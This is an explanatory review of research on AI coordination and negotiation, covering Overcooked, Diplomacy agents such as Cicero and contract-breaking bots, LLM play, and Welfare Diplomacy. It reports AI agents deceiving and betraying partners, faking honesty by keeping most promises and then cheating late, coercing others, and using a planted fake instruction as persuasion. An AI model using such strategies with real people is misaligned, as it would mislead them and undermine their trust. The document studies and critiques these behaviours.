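Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that Overcooked mostly tests how well agents handle unfamiliar situations, rather than how well they coordinate. A new partner may leave a plate on an unusual counter or arrive a moment late. An agent that has never seen this situation may freeze, even if both players are following the same plan.

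A variant of the cat-or-dog guessing game illustrates the problem. Alice presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can always work out the answer. Agents trained by self-play still fail with new partners who press buttons the agents never used in training, so they need more experience rather than a shared convention.

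To test this explanation in the kitchen, Gessler and colleagues had every pair of ten agents play together and saved every tenth state of the game. Each agent then trained with itself, starting from these saved states. The researchers repeated this ten times during training. The agents never trained with each other, so they could not learn a shared convention that way.

| Layout | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Saved states: self-play | Saved states: cross-play |
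|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The first two layouts had almost no gap. In Forced Coordination, practice from the saved states nearly closed the gap, which is strong evidence that unfamiliar states cause much of the trouble between agents. But a gap of 71 points remained in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit, so Gessler and colleagues overstate their result when they say they nearly closed the gap on every layout. The saved states also came from games between the same agents that they later tested together, an advantage an agent would not have with an unfamiliar partner. The researchers did not repeat the test with people.

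Their new version of the game makes communication necessary. Chefs see only nearby squares, the recipe varies, and in the new layouts it may be visible to only one chef. In some kitchens, that chef can give up points to press a button that shows the recipe to the other. In the simpler of these kitchens, self-play agents scored 154 when paired with themselves and −55 when paired with others. Scores can be negative because mistakes can lose points. Practice from saved states raised the score with others only to −17. Fictitious co-play did best with new partners, at 46, but none of the methods solved the new layouts.

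If unfamiliar situations are the main problem, training in many kitchens should help even with a single partner. Carroll and colleagues suggested this in 2019, and Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tried it in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. They trained agents by self-play on these kitchens and kept the five original layouts for testing. When paired with unfamiliar partners on those five layouts, the agents did better than fictitious co-play agents that had trained on them. The fictitious co-play agents scored 0 on 100 other new kitchens.

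Eighty people then played with the agents in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The many-kitchen agents again scored higher than fictitious co-play, but lower than E3T, a method that trains in the test kitchen with a partner whose moves are partly random. Judging by score alone would therefore favor E3T, even though people rated the many-kitchen agents as more adaptable and less frustrating, and collided with them least. Jha and colleagues suggest that giving way to a person who is playing badly can lower the score.

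Researchers disagree about how far this ability extends. Jha and colleagues' generator moves the pots, ingredients and serving counters around but takes its walls from the five original layouts. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) instead trains agents on generated kitchens that do not borrow from the test layouts. Its best method averaged 13 points on the five original layouts, compared with 217 for agents trained on them. Part of the difficulty is generating kitchens that give agents useful practice, since about a quarter of the paper's randomly generated kitchens were impossible to solve.

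Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained Jha and colleagues' agents and tested them on 32 further kitchens, including rotated, mirrored and narrowed ones. The agents averaged 0.46 points, or about one soup every 43 games. The test was preliminary, but it gives serious reason to doubt that these agents had learned to cooperate in general. Training on varied kitchens seems to help agents work with new partners when the new kitchen resembles the training ones, and much less when it does not.

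The newest result comes from varying both partners and kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, first trained a pool of partners across many kitchens, then trained a new agent with that pool, again across many kitchens. The agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like next, which is hard to do without anticipating the partner. Playing with 73 people on two of the original layouts, it scored higher than agents trained with five other methods, including fictitious co-play and Jha and colleagues' method. The tests with people did not include E3T, which had beaten Jha and colleagues' agents.

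The new agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, if the partner was well trained, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to add the next one. With a weaker partner, it went to another pot where its onion would complete a soup. But the kitchens came from Jha and colleagues' generator, so it remains doubtful whether the agent would adapt as well in very different kitchens.

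Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study coordination with new partners. Almost all of them vary the partners but give little attention to varying the kitchen layout. The five standard layouts probably encouraged this, because an agent could score well without ever playing on another layout.

Language models have general knowledge of cooking, but that does not guarantee teamwork. *Collab-Overcooked* (2025) tested 13 models on 30 tasks. The models were good at understanding the goal but much weaker at starting a collaboration and adapting as it went on. Models have improved a lot since then, so these results are more useful for deciding which skills to test separately than for judging what current models can do.

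### What a shared reward leaves untrained

Overcooked rewards a disposition to accommodate a partner who is assumed to share the agent's goal, but only when the partner's habits affect the agent's best move. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) makes this condition central to its choice of kitchens. If a chef can do equally well without paying attention to its partner, training does not reward it for learning about the partner.

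Chefs in Overcooked also have nothing to bargain over, because both earn the same no matter who carries the onions or serves the soup. If each chef earned points only for the soups it served, both would want to serve. One might offer to carry onions now in return for serving later, and they would need some way to enforce the deal. With a shared reward, agents never have to learn to make or demand such commitments.

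These agents also don't learn to guard against exploitation. Yu and colleagues' agent learns to go along with a partner who insists on tomatoes, which is sensible when the alternative is a ruined soup. In a mixed-motive game, the same habit would let a partner get its way by being stubborn or pretending to have a strong preference. Sarkar and colleagues trained the saboteurs out of their pool, and Carroll and colleagues left uncooperative people out of their main analysis. Both choices were reasonable for studying coordination, but they removed the partners that would have tested an agent's caution.

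Hanabi and other common-interest games share these limits, even when new players, hidden information or new kitchens make coordination harder. Games with hidden preferences come closer to testing caution, because the partner and the agent have different goals. But Yu and colleagues freeze the partners before training the final agent, so a partner can keep to its own preferences but cannot learn to exploit the agent's willingness to give way.

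## Diplomacy: alliances, promises and betrayal

Diplomacy is a board game about war in Europe in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Players need allies to make progress, but only one can win outright, so everyone has to judge how long an ally will stay loyal. Players of Hanabi and Overcooked never face this problem because they share a reward.

### The rules

Each player controls one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. A player who controls 18 supply centres wins. Supply centres also determine how many armies and fleets a power can keep.

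On each main turn, players first talk privately in pairs. They can discuss anything, and their agreements are not binding. Then everyone submits orders simultaneously. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. Fleets can also carry armies across water. When one unit attacks another, the side with more support wins, and a tie usually leaves both where they were. A player acting alone therefore makes little progress against an equally strong opponent.

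Suppose England has an army in Belgium, France has one in Burgundy and Germany has one in the Ruhr. Neither France nor Germany can take Belgium alone, but if Germany supports a French attack, France wins two to one. Germany gets nothing this turn, so it will expect a favour later. It also takes a risk, because Burgundy borders Munich, a German supply centre. If Munich is empty, France can promise to attack Belgium and march into Munich instead. Germany will find out only when the players reveal their orders.

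### When breaking a promise pays

Most games end without an outright winner, and the players then divide the score. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a common way to do this. A player's share is

s² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₇²),

where s is that player's number of supply centres and s₁ to s₇ are the numbers for all seven.

The shares always add up to 100%, so the game is zero-sum among the seven players. But two allies can gain together at the expense of the other five. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. If France and Germany help each other reach 10 centres apiece, with England and Turkey on 7 apiece, each ally gets 33.6%.

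Now suppose France can take two German centres on the last turn. Its share rises to 47.1%, Germany's falls to 20.9%, and Germany has no time to respond. Five years earlier, France might have lost more than it gained from the same attack, because it would have turned an ally into an enemy while England and Turkey could still take advantage of the fighting. Breaking a promise benefits a player when the immediate gain is larger than the value of the ally's future help plus the damage that the ally and others can do in revenge. This is most likely late in the game, or when the ally has become too weak to retaliate.

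### Agents that punish broken agreements

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studies this calculation with agents that negotiate through formal contracts instead of conversation. The agents had already learned to play Diplomacy without talking, and now had two ways to make deals. In the simpler one, two agents could agree to leave each other's units and supply centres alone for a turn, and in the richer one they could agree on exact moves for both sides. Each agent simulated possible outcomes of various contracts and looked for the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal.

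When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not. Kramár and colleagues then allowed some agents to break their contracts. These agents signed a contract, assumed the other side would honour it, and chose whichever move then looked best. They won two to three times as often as agents that kept their contracts.

The researchers tried two defences. One kind of agent refused to negotiate again with anyone who had broken a contract with it. Another kind tried to make the offender lose. It chose moves that maximised

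Vᵢ − αVⱼ,

where Vᵢ is its own chance of winning, Vⱼ is the offender's, and α is the weight it puts on punishment, which the researchers set to 1. Refusing to negotiate reduced the advantage of cheating, and punishment worked better still. When most of the players were punishers, contract-breakers won less often than they did.

Finally, the researchers tuned a contract-breaker to do as well as possible against six punishers. It kept every contract until the immediate gain from cheating rose above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate fell below another. The best version kept 99.7–99.8% of its contracts. Under the simpler kind of deal, it first cheated on turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns. It won 53% of those games, but it cheated only when its rivals were already weak, so cheating does not fully explain that win rate. Over all games, it won just 1.0–1.7%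 more often than the punishers.

This agent kept its word only while doing so benefited it, yet it broke so few contracts that a simple count would make it look almost perfectly honest. A test that stopped at turn 80 would have missed much of its cheating. Diplomacy can therefore train an agent to keep nearly all its promises without giving it any general disposition to keep them.

A punisher also gives up some of its own chance of winning to hurt another agent. Kramár and colleagues found that agents have some incentive to stop punishing, so a population of punishers is only close to stable. They suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents could help. In a single game, an agent that cheats on the last turn has no future reputation to lose.

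### How Cicero plans and talks

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, negotiates with people in ordinary English. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it partly on 40,408 human games containing almost 13 million messages, because self-play alone was not enough. An earlier agent that learned only through self-play was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy, but did badly in games with several people because it did not behave as human allies expected.

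On each turn, Cicero predicts what every player will do. A program trained on human games makes a first guess, τᵢ, from the board and the conversation so far. A planning method called piKL then refines it by assuming that each player i chooses the policy πᵢ that maximises

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ‖τᵢ).

The first term is the player's expected result, given the policies π₋ᵢ of everyone else. D measures how far the policy departs from the human guess, and λ sets the penalty for departing from it. As λ increases, the prediction shifts from whatever serves the player best toward typical human play. If England promises to retreat, Cicero considers a retreat more likely, but less so if England would gain a lot by staying.

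Cicero chooses its own move in a similar way but with a smaller λ, so its move can depart further from what the conversation suggests than the moves it predicts for other players can.

Next, Cicero decides what to say. The planner gives the language model an "intent", a set of moves for Cicero and for the player it is addressing. Cicero's part is the move it currently plans to make. The other player's part is the move that is best for Cicero among those the player is reasonably likely to make, including ones that would benefit that player. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the other player's help, the language model might write a message asking for that help. Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the move in its latest plan.

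To train the language model, the researchers had to label millions of human messages with the moves they referred to. The moves people made were an unreliable guide, because people sometimes lied. The researchers therefore estimated, for each turn, how likely a player was to receive a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They removed the 5% of turns with the highest estimates from the labelling program's training data.

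Cicero also filters its messages before sending them. One set of filters screens for nonsense. Another filter removes messages that make Cicero's planned move seem less likely, since these probably contradict the plan. In a test, this filter caught 65% of the 20 contradictory messages. A value filter predicts how the recipient will react to each message and discards the ones that would hurt Cicero most, such as a message that reveals an attack.

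Meta had a strategic reason to want an honest agent. In a public question-and-answer session, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, said that the best players rarely lie because lying destroys the trust they have built. But the design makes Cicero honest only in the narrow sense that what it says about its next move should match its plan at that moment. It can hide an attack or change its plan without telling an ally. The design does less to keep Cicero honest about later turns. The intents for those turns come from a program that imitates human players, so a promise about next year reflects what a person might plan rather than anything Cicero has decided to do.

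Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know they were playing with an AI. It averaged 25.8% of the score, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero's dialogue "largely honest and helpful". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, said that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab", but Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* also quotes him as saying that "sometimes it changes its mind".

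Park, Goldstein and colleagues read transcripts of Cicero's games and disagreed in *AI Deception* (2023). They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than telling the truth. The definition is based on patterns of behaviour, so a program can meet it without having beliefs or intentions.

In the main example, Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England against any invasion there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. In the same game, it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then suggested to Germany that they attack England. Cicero finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

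In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. It explained that it had expected Russia to betray it first. After a ten-minute technical failure, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had planned the attack with Germany before it reassured England. This sequence is strong evidence that England was misled, but weaker evidence that Cicero planned to mislead it, because Cicero plans again after every message. It could have dropped the attack while talking to England and returned to it later. Cicero's internal plans at the time of each message would be better evidence than the transcript.

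These examples show that Cicero could mislead people, but they do not show how often it did. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in 24 new games. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero controlled the other powers. The human players knew that an AI was playing. They entered their planned moves before each round of talks and marked which messages were lies.

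The researchers trained a program to extract promised and suggested moves from the messages. Let a be a move that player i promises to player j, and let Fᵢ be the set of orders that i finally submits. Then

BC = 1 if a ∉ Fᵢ, and 0 otherwise,

so a broken commitment is a promised move that does not appear in the final orders. For persuasion, let a be a move that i suggests to j, and let Iⱼ be the moves that j was planning before the talks. Then

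Per = 1 if a ∈ Fⱼ and a ∉ Iⱼ, and 0 otherwise.

Player i has persuaded player j if j makes the suggested move without having planned it beforehand.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

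By these measures, Cicero was about half as likely as a person to break a commitment to a human in any given message, and about half as persuasive, but it still won 20 of the 24 games.

However, the first comparison depends heavily on whether broken commitments are counted per message or per player. Cicero sent about twice as many messages per game as a human player did. Wongkamjan and colleagues' totals work out to about 1.3 broken commitments per game for each Cicero and 1.4 for each person, so Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than humans did but almost as many per game.

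The detector also made many mistakes. In a check of 4,792 messages, it flagged 39, and experts agreed with 20 of those flags (a precision of 0.51). It missed another 8 (a recall of 0.71). Some false alarms came from misread sentences. For example, Italy promised to retreat from Serbia if another unit forced it out, but the detector read this as a promise to move into Serbia and marked it as broken. If such errors were more common with human messages than with Cicero's, the true difference between humans and Cicero would be smaller.

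The persuasion measure was more accurate, with a precision of 0.81, but the result is hard to interpret. People may have resisted Cicero because they suspected it was an AI, and they were good at spotting it by the end of a game. They thought 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They also lied more to Cicero, marking about 5% of their messages to it as lies, compared with 2% of their messages to each other.

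Park and colleagues' examples are compatible with a low rate of broken commitments, partly because the detector would miss most of these examples. It checks whether a player makes a promised move on the same turn. It would miss Cicero's offer to defend England if someone attacked, because the offer was conditional, and Cicero's agreement with Russia, because that came before the turn on which Cicero attacked. The story about a girlfriend did not involve a move. Cicero's suggestion to Germany would count only if Cicero then made a move that it had just promised England not to make. Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses false promises of alliance and deception that develops over a long conversation.

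Even a perfect detector could find a low rate of deception in a game that Cicero won by deceiving someone, because a player may send hundreds of honest messages about small moves and one false reassurance that wins the game. Kramár and colleagues' contract-breaker similarly kept almost all its contracts. Most plausibly, Meta's design made Cicero fairly reliable about its immediate moves but did not stop it from misleading people about its alliances and longer-term plans. Meta claimed that Cicero never intentionally backstabs, which the design could not guarantee.

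Cicero's success is also weak evidence of skill at negotiation. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero in which only three of the seven players could send messages. The most helpful form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, an effect too small to distinguish from chance, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Communication can clearly be valuable in Diplomacy, since Kramár and colleagues' agents won far more often when they could make binding deals, but Cicero was good enough at tactics to win without much help from negotiation. A developer who selected agents by their Diplomacy scores could therefore easily end up selecting for tactics rather than negotiating skill.

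### Language models without special training

Newer language models can play Diplomacy without any training on the game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that describes the board in text, collects messages and asks each model for its orders. In their main test, the model being tested played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model.

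To measure honesty, the researchers used one copy of GPT-4o to find promises in France's messages and another to judge whether France's next orders kept them. Over eight games per model, the average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. This share varied greatly with the kind of promise.

| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
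|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| To stay out of a conflict | 10.4% | 25.3% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| Not to attack, or to protect | 18.9% | 34.1% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| To attack together | 59.8% | 62.3% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| To support a unit or position | 65.8% | 74.4% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

These figures are not comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, because that is a share of all messages, and most messages contain no promise. The judge's instructions also defined promises much more broadly, including phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should...", which may only be suggestions.

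Duffy and colleagues think the pattern shows that models understand the strategic disadvantages of keeping a promise, because they keep the promises that restrict them least. Inaction and mistakes could explain much of the pattern more simply. Many models, especially small ones, ordered their units to stay put more than half the time, which is enough to keep a promise to stay out of a conflict. Helping another power requires a correctly written support order, which the models often got wrong. The judge counted failure to provide promised support as a broken promise, so some of the "betrayals" were probably mistakes.

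The check on the judge was also limited, because it compared GPT-4o only with itself. Three copies with different randomness settings assessed 50 messages and agreed 84% of the time. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.5. That is moderate consistency, but it does not show whether a person would have agreed with the judgments. The high rates are a good reason not to take these models' promises at face value, but a poor estimate of how often the models meant to deceive.

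Other results show how much a model's behaviour can depend on its opponent. In one game, Kimi-K2 threatened Italy, played by the weaker Devstral-Small, until Italy gave in to all its demands, then invaded anyway. In another, Kimi-K2, playing Turkey against the stronger o3, gave up Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire although it could have defended itself. It kept asking for cooperation after o3 broke the deal, and passed on information about the other powers as o3 eliminated it. These are only two games, but a researcher who saw only one would get a misleading picture of the model.

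Friendly relations may also restrain a model. o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without communication but by only 0.65 with it, and the smaller lead could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3, which stayed on good terms with other players even as its army grew, was reluctant to attack its allies.

The researchers also tested ways of persuading hostile opponents. A model playing Turkey had one round of talks to improve its relations with six powers that all considered it an enemy. The researchers told it to use reason, an apology, lies, or an appeal to empathy or fairness. Lies and apologies worked markedly better than the other approaches, but planting a fake instruction in a message shifted the other players' attitudes most. Every target was a copy of Mistral-Small, so the result may reflect that model's weaknesses more than how persuasion works in general. An attempt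 counted as a success if a power changed its stated attitude to Turkey, whether or not it then helped Turkey on the board.

Finally, Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions to make models more aggressive. The last version told them that staying put never wins and that their units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". Devstral-Small, playing France, went from winning 3 games in 10 to 9 in 10. The share of Mistral-Small's orders that kept units in place fell from 58.9% to 24.1%.

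This is strong evidence that instructions can change how a model plays, but weaker evidence that aggression wins games, because the new prompts also gave more examples of how to write support orders. The new prompts encouraged attacks rather than lies, and the researchers did not report whether they led models to break more promises. Even the standard prompt told models to "expand aggressively" in pursuit of world domination, so the promise-breaking rates do not show how the same models would behave if asked to be trustworthy partners.

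### Training a language model on Diplomacy

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-235B by reinforcement learning on Diplomacy games with full negotiation. The model gained 1 point for each supply centre it took and lost 1 for each it gave up, with a smaller bonus for holding more centres than it started with. It also earned 0.02 for each message it sent during the main turns, whatever the message said. The reward included nothing for keeping promises or for how other powers did. Researchers can change such incentives without changing the board, as in Welfare Diplomacy.

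Yan and colleagues then looked for ways the model's behaviour changed during training. They showed other language models two short samples, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which was which. They then asked again after describing a behaviour that might have changed, and counted the description as useful if it improved the answers. The behaviours in the useful descriptions included adopting the persona of Napoleon, asking questions to gather intelligence, and dividing the map into "your area" and "my area".

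A language model that summarised the games had also suggested a more worrying change in how the agent proposed pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers. This description did not significantly improve the answers (p = 0.65). But each sample was only 250 tokens (roughly 200 words), and a false promise may be impossible to recognise without seeing both the offer and the later attack. The test therefore does not show whether training for supply centres made the model more deceptive.

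## Welfare Diplomacy: the same board with a different score

In standard Diplomacy, the players' shares always add up to the same total, so no agreement can benefit all seven players. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) keeps the board, the units and the private talks but changes what players earn points for. The same language model played both versions. This is probably the closest anyone has come so far to a controlled test of how scoring shapes social behaviour, although the two versions differed in more than the score.

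### Three rule changes

Welfare Diplomacy rewards players for keeping fewer units than their supply centres allow, whereas players in standard Diplomacy usually want as many as they can have. Each winter, after building or disbanding units, every player receives welfare points equal to its number of supply centres minus its number of units. The game ends after a fixed number of years rather than when someone reaches 18 centres. It has no winner, so each player tries to collect as many points as it can, regardless of how many the others have.

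France, for example, starts with three centres and three units. Suppose it takes Spain and Portugal in the first year, which gives it five centres. If it builds two more units that winter, it earns 5 − 5 = 0 points. If it disbands two units instead, it earns 5 − 1 = 4. Nobody can take those points away later, but France has only one unit left to defend five centres.

### What the new score was meant to fix

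One of the three requirements Mukobi and colleagues set for their benchmark is that all players can gain by cooperating and that it is rational for each of them to do so. In game-theoretic terms, some Nash equilibria should be Pareto improvements on others, and reaching the better ones should take skill at cooperation. Standard Diplomacy fails this requirement because its total score is fixed. In Welfare Diplomacy, the seven players together earn nothing if they keep a unit for every centre, but 34 points a year if they hold all 34 centres and keep no units.

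Skilled play in Welfare Diplomacy should also depend more on cooperating with everyone than on betrayal or collusion (deals that benefit some players at the expense of others). In standard Diplomacy, every alliance is such a deal, and a player who wants to win outright must eventually turn on its allies. Mukobi and colleagues therefore expect a skilled player of the standard game to put much of its effort into deceiving and undermining others.

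Finally, the game should contain bargaining problems, in which players prefer different efficient agreements and everyone risks a worse result if they cannot settle on one. Two allies in standard Diplomacy may argue over who gets Belgium, but the seven players as a group lose nothing if talks fail. In Welfare Diplomacy, the same argument can lead both sides to keep armies that reduce the points they earn each winter.

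A simpler scoring change, such as giving players the square root of their number of centres, would also have made joint gains possible. A player with five centres would gain about 0.21 by taking a sixth and lose about 0.24 by losing one, so many players might prefer to leave each other alone. But they could do this while staying fully armed, which requires little trust. In Welfare Diplomacy, keeping armies lowers a player's score, so players can gain by trusting their neighbours enough to disband their own armies.

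### Why disarming early takes trust

Suppose all the players have disbanded their units, and France and Germany each earn five points a year from five centres. If France builds one army, it earns 4 that winter instead of 5. The next autumn, it marches into an empty German centre, disbands the army and earns 6. France has now regained the point it lost, and it gains an extra point every further year that it keeps the sixth centre. Disarmament is stable only if other players will respond quickly enough to make this unprofitable.

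Mukobi and colleagues prove that such a response is possible on a simplified board. Each player starts with one unit in a home centre, next to a neutral centre. The neutral centres all border one another. Everyone takes their neutral centre in the first year, keeps their unit until the winter of year k and then disbands it. A player therefore earns 2 − 1 = 1 point a year before year k, and 2 points a year from then on. Over a game of T years, the total is

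(k − 1) + 2(T − k + 1) = 2T − k + 1.

In a ten-year game, each player gets 20 points if all players disarm in the first winter, and 11 if all wait until the last.

Waiting until the last winter is easy to sustain, because a lone unit cannot push another out of a centre. A player could deviate by disarming early, but others would then occupy its empty centres. Disarming in the first winter is riskier, because a player who cheated could keep its unit, build a second and take two empty centres the following year. It would earn nothing in the first winter, but if nobody responded, it could then disband and earn 4 points a year, for a total of 36 instead of 20.

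The other players can prevent this by rebuilding and retaking the centres together. Mukobi and colleagues show that, with at least six players, a player cannot gain by cheating if the others respond correctly. The exception is a plan to disarm in the third-to-last year, which leaves a cheat enough time to gain but the others too little time to retaliate. Earlier disarmament is therefore better for everyone, but it requires more coordination.

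The proof shows that joint punishment would work, but not that players would want to carry it out. A player earns one point fewer each winter for every new unit they keep, so they may prefer to let others do the punishing. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that punishers may have an incentive to stop, a problem that Kramár and colleagues also found with their Diplomacy agents. If a potential cheat expects the punishers to stop, the threat is not credible. The proof also covers only the simplified board, though Mukobi and colleagues conjecture that similar equilibria exist on the full map.

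Welfare Diplomacy uses a variation of this board to show how a bargaining problem can arise. Two players now have only one neutral centre between them. Whoever gets it earns 2 points a year after disarming, while the other earns 1, so over ten years one gets 20 points and the other 10. Either arrangement can be an efficient Nash equilibrium, but each player prefers the one in which it gets the centre. If both keep trying to enter the centre at once, neither gets it. On the real map, Austria, Italy, Russia and Turkey could have a similar dispute over the four neutral centres in the Balkans.

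### Measuring welfare and exploitability

A benchmark for this game needs to measure how well the group does and whether a selfish player could take advantage of it. Mukobi and colleagues measure the group's result by root Nash welfare. If uᵢ is player i's average number of welfare points per year, this is

(u₁ × u₂ × … × u₇)^(1/7).

With two players, the formula uses a square root instead. If both earn 3 points a year, their root Nash welfare is √(3 × 3) = 3. If one earns 5 and the other 1, the total is still 6, but root Nash welfare falls to √5, about 2.2. If one earns all 6, it falls to zero. The measure therefore rewards a high total but penalises inequality, and it is zero if any player earns no points.

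The highest possible score on the full map is about 4.84. To reach it, the players divide the neutral centres peacefully in the first year and then disband all their units. Six players end up with five centres and one with four, since the map's 34 centres do not divide evenly among seven players.

For exploitability, the researchers replace one or two of the agents with exploiters and compare their results with what the same powers earn in ordinary play. Let C be the group of exploiters. The measure is

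E = max over C of min over i in C of (uᵢ when C exploits − uᵢ in ordinary play).

Suppose England normally earns 2.5 points a year but earns 4 as the only exploiter. Its gain is 1.5, which is also the exploitability if no other power gains more. If two powers exploit together and gain 2 and 0.5, the pair's result is the smaller gain, 0.5, because a joint betrayal has to benefit both.

### Peaceful play among copies

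The researchers tested six models from 2023: GPT-4, an earlier version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2 70B. In each game, copies of one model controlled all seven powers. Most games lasted ten years, with three rounds of messages before each set of orders. They ran only five games per condition because the prompts for one game usually exceeded three million tokens.

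GPT-4 achieved the highest root Nash welfare, followed by Claude 2.0, and both did better than a program that played random moves. Many of the other agents did no better than random, so the claim in the paper's introduction that most agents attained high welfare is too strong. Llama 2 took no new centres, then alternated between disbanding and rebuilding its units. Even the best models held fewer centres than players would in the ideal peaceful game.

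Welfare was much lower when agents could not send messages, and it tended to rise with more rounds of negotiation. The agents' ability to submit valid orders barely changed, so the improvement probably came from better coordination.

In a comparison using GPT-4, players took centres from one another much more often in standard Diplomacy than in Welfare Diplomacy. GPT-4 was about equally good at submitting valid orders in both games, so basic competence does not explain the difference.

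GPT-4's messages and private reasoning also differed between the two games. In Welfare Diplomacy, GPT-4 agents took neutral centres, soon began disbanding and did not rearm. They rarely tried to enter occupied territory and did not plot with some players against others. In the standard game, England planned to "play along with Germany for now" while preparing a possible surprise attack, and Austria assured Russia that Galicia would become a demilitarised zone while ordering another army into it. Still, GPT-4 fought far less in standard Diplomacy than people typically do.

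Counting captured centres is a rough way to measure betrayal. A player can capture a centre after openly declaring war, or deceive a neighbour without capturing anything. The count also includes centres that players give away voluntarily, although this did not seem to happen in practice. The count is good evidence that GPT-4 was less aggressive in Welfare Diplomacy. The examples suggest it was also less deceptive, but Mukobi and colleagues did not measure how often it lied.

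The peaceful games also involved little bargaining. When Austria said it planned to move towards Serbia and Bulgaria, Turkey replied that it wanted Bulgaria too, and Austria gave way immediately. Disputes like this should test negotiation, but an agent that concedes at once learns nothing about reaching a fair compromise with a stubborn partner.

### One exploiter among peaceful agents

Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter to test whether the agents could protect themselves. It plays like the peaceful GPT-4 agent at first. Once three years have passed or the other players have ten or fewer units between them, it switches to a program trained by reinforcement learning on standard Diplomacy without messages. This program attacks the poorly defended centres. When the exploiter has captured more than ten centres, or only two years remain, it returns to the GPT-4 strategy, disbands its units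 and collects welfare points.

A single exploiter could profit at the expense of the other six players. Two exploiters took more of the map but split it, so the measured gain was smaller. But when all seven players used the exploiter's strategy, welfare was lower than among ordinary GPT-4 agents.

The victims stayed trusting despite clear signs of aggression. In one game, Germany captured an English home centre. England had no units left, but it still praised the powers for "prioritizing welfare and upholding non-aggression pacts". Austria admitted that Germany's aggression was worrying, then disbanded its only unit. In another game, Russia captured all of Turkey's centres, and Turkey remained "optimistic about our collective commitment to peace and welfare". Mukobi and colleagues chose these two games because the exploiters did especially well, but they describe the agents in general as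 extremely trusting.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the missing disposition, robustness to exploitation. A robust agent cooperates with cooperative partners but stops when it sees evidence that another player is uncooperative. GPT-4 did not need this disposition to achieve high welfare among copies of itself, because none of the copies attacked. A researcher who looked only at welfare could easily mistake unconditional trust for skill at cooperation.

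Mukobi and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked the capability to punish defectors, but part of the problem may have been disposition. In standard Diplomacy, the same model, GPT-4, identified threats and planned its defence, so it could at least recognise that a neighbour might attack. It seems to have stopped applying this knowledge when the rules emphasised welfare. However, organising six players to fight back is harder than noticing a threat, and the experiment does not show whether GPT-4 could have done it with better instructions.

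The size of the losses is also uncertain, though the finding that peaceful agents can be exploited is convincing. The researchers ran only one game for each choice of exploiter and reported the largest gain, which tends to overstate the typical gain when results are noisy. But they tested only one kind of exploiter, and a better one could have gained more.

It also complicates the claim that skilled play in Welfare Diplomacy needs little betrayal. This may be true among players who punish cheats, but a player can gain a lot by betraying others who are as trusting as these agents. An agent trained with such partners by reinforcement learning could learn to promise peace, wait for them to disarm and then attack.

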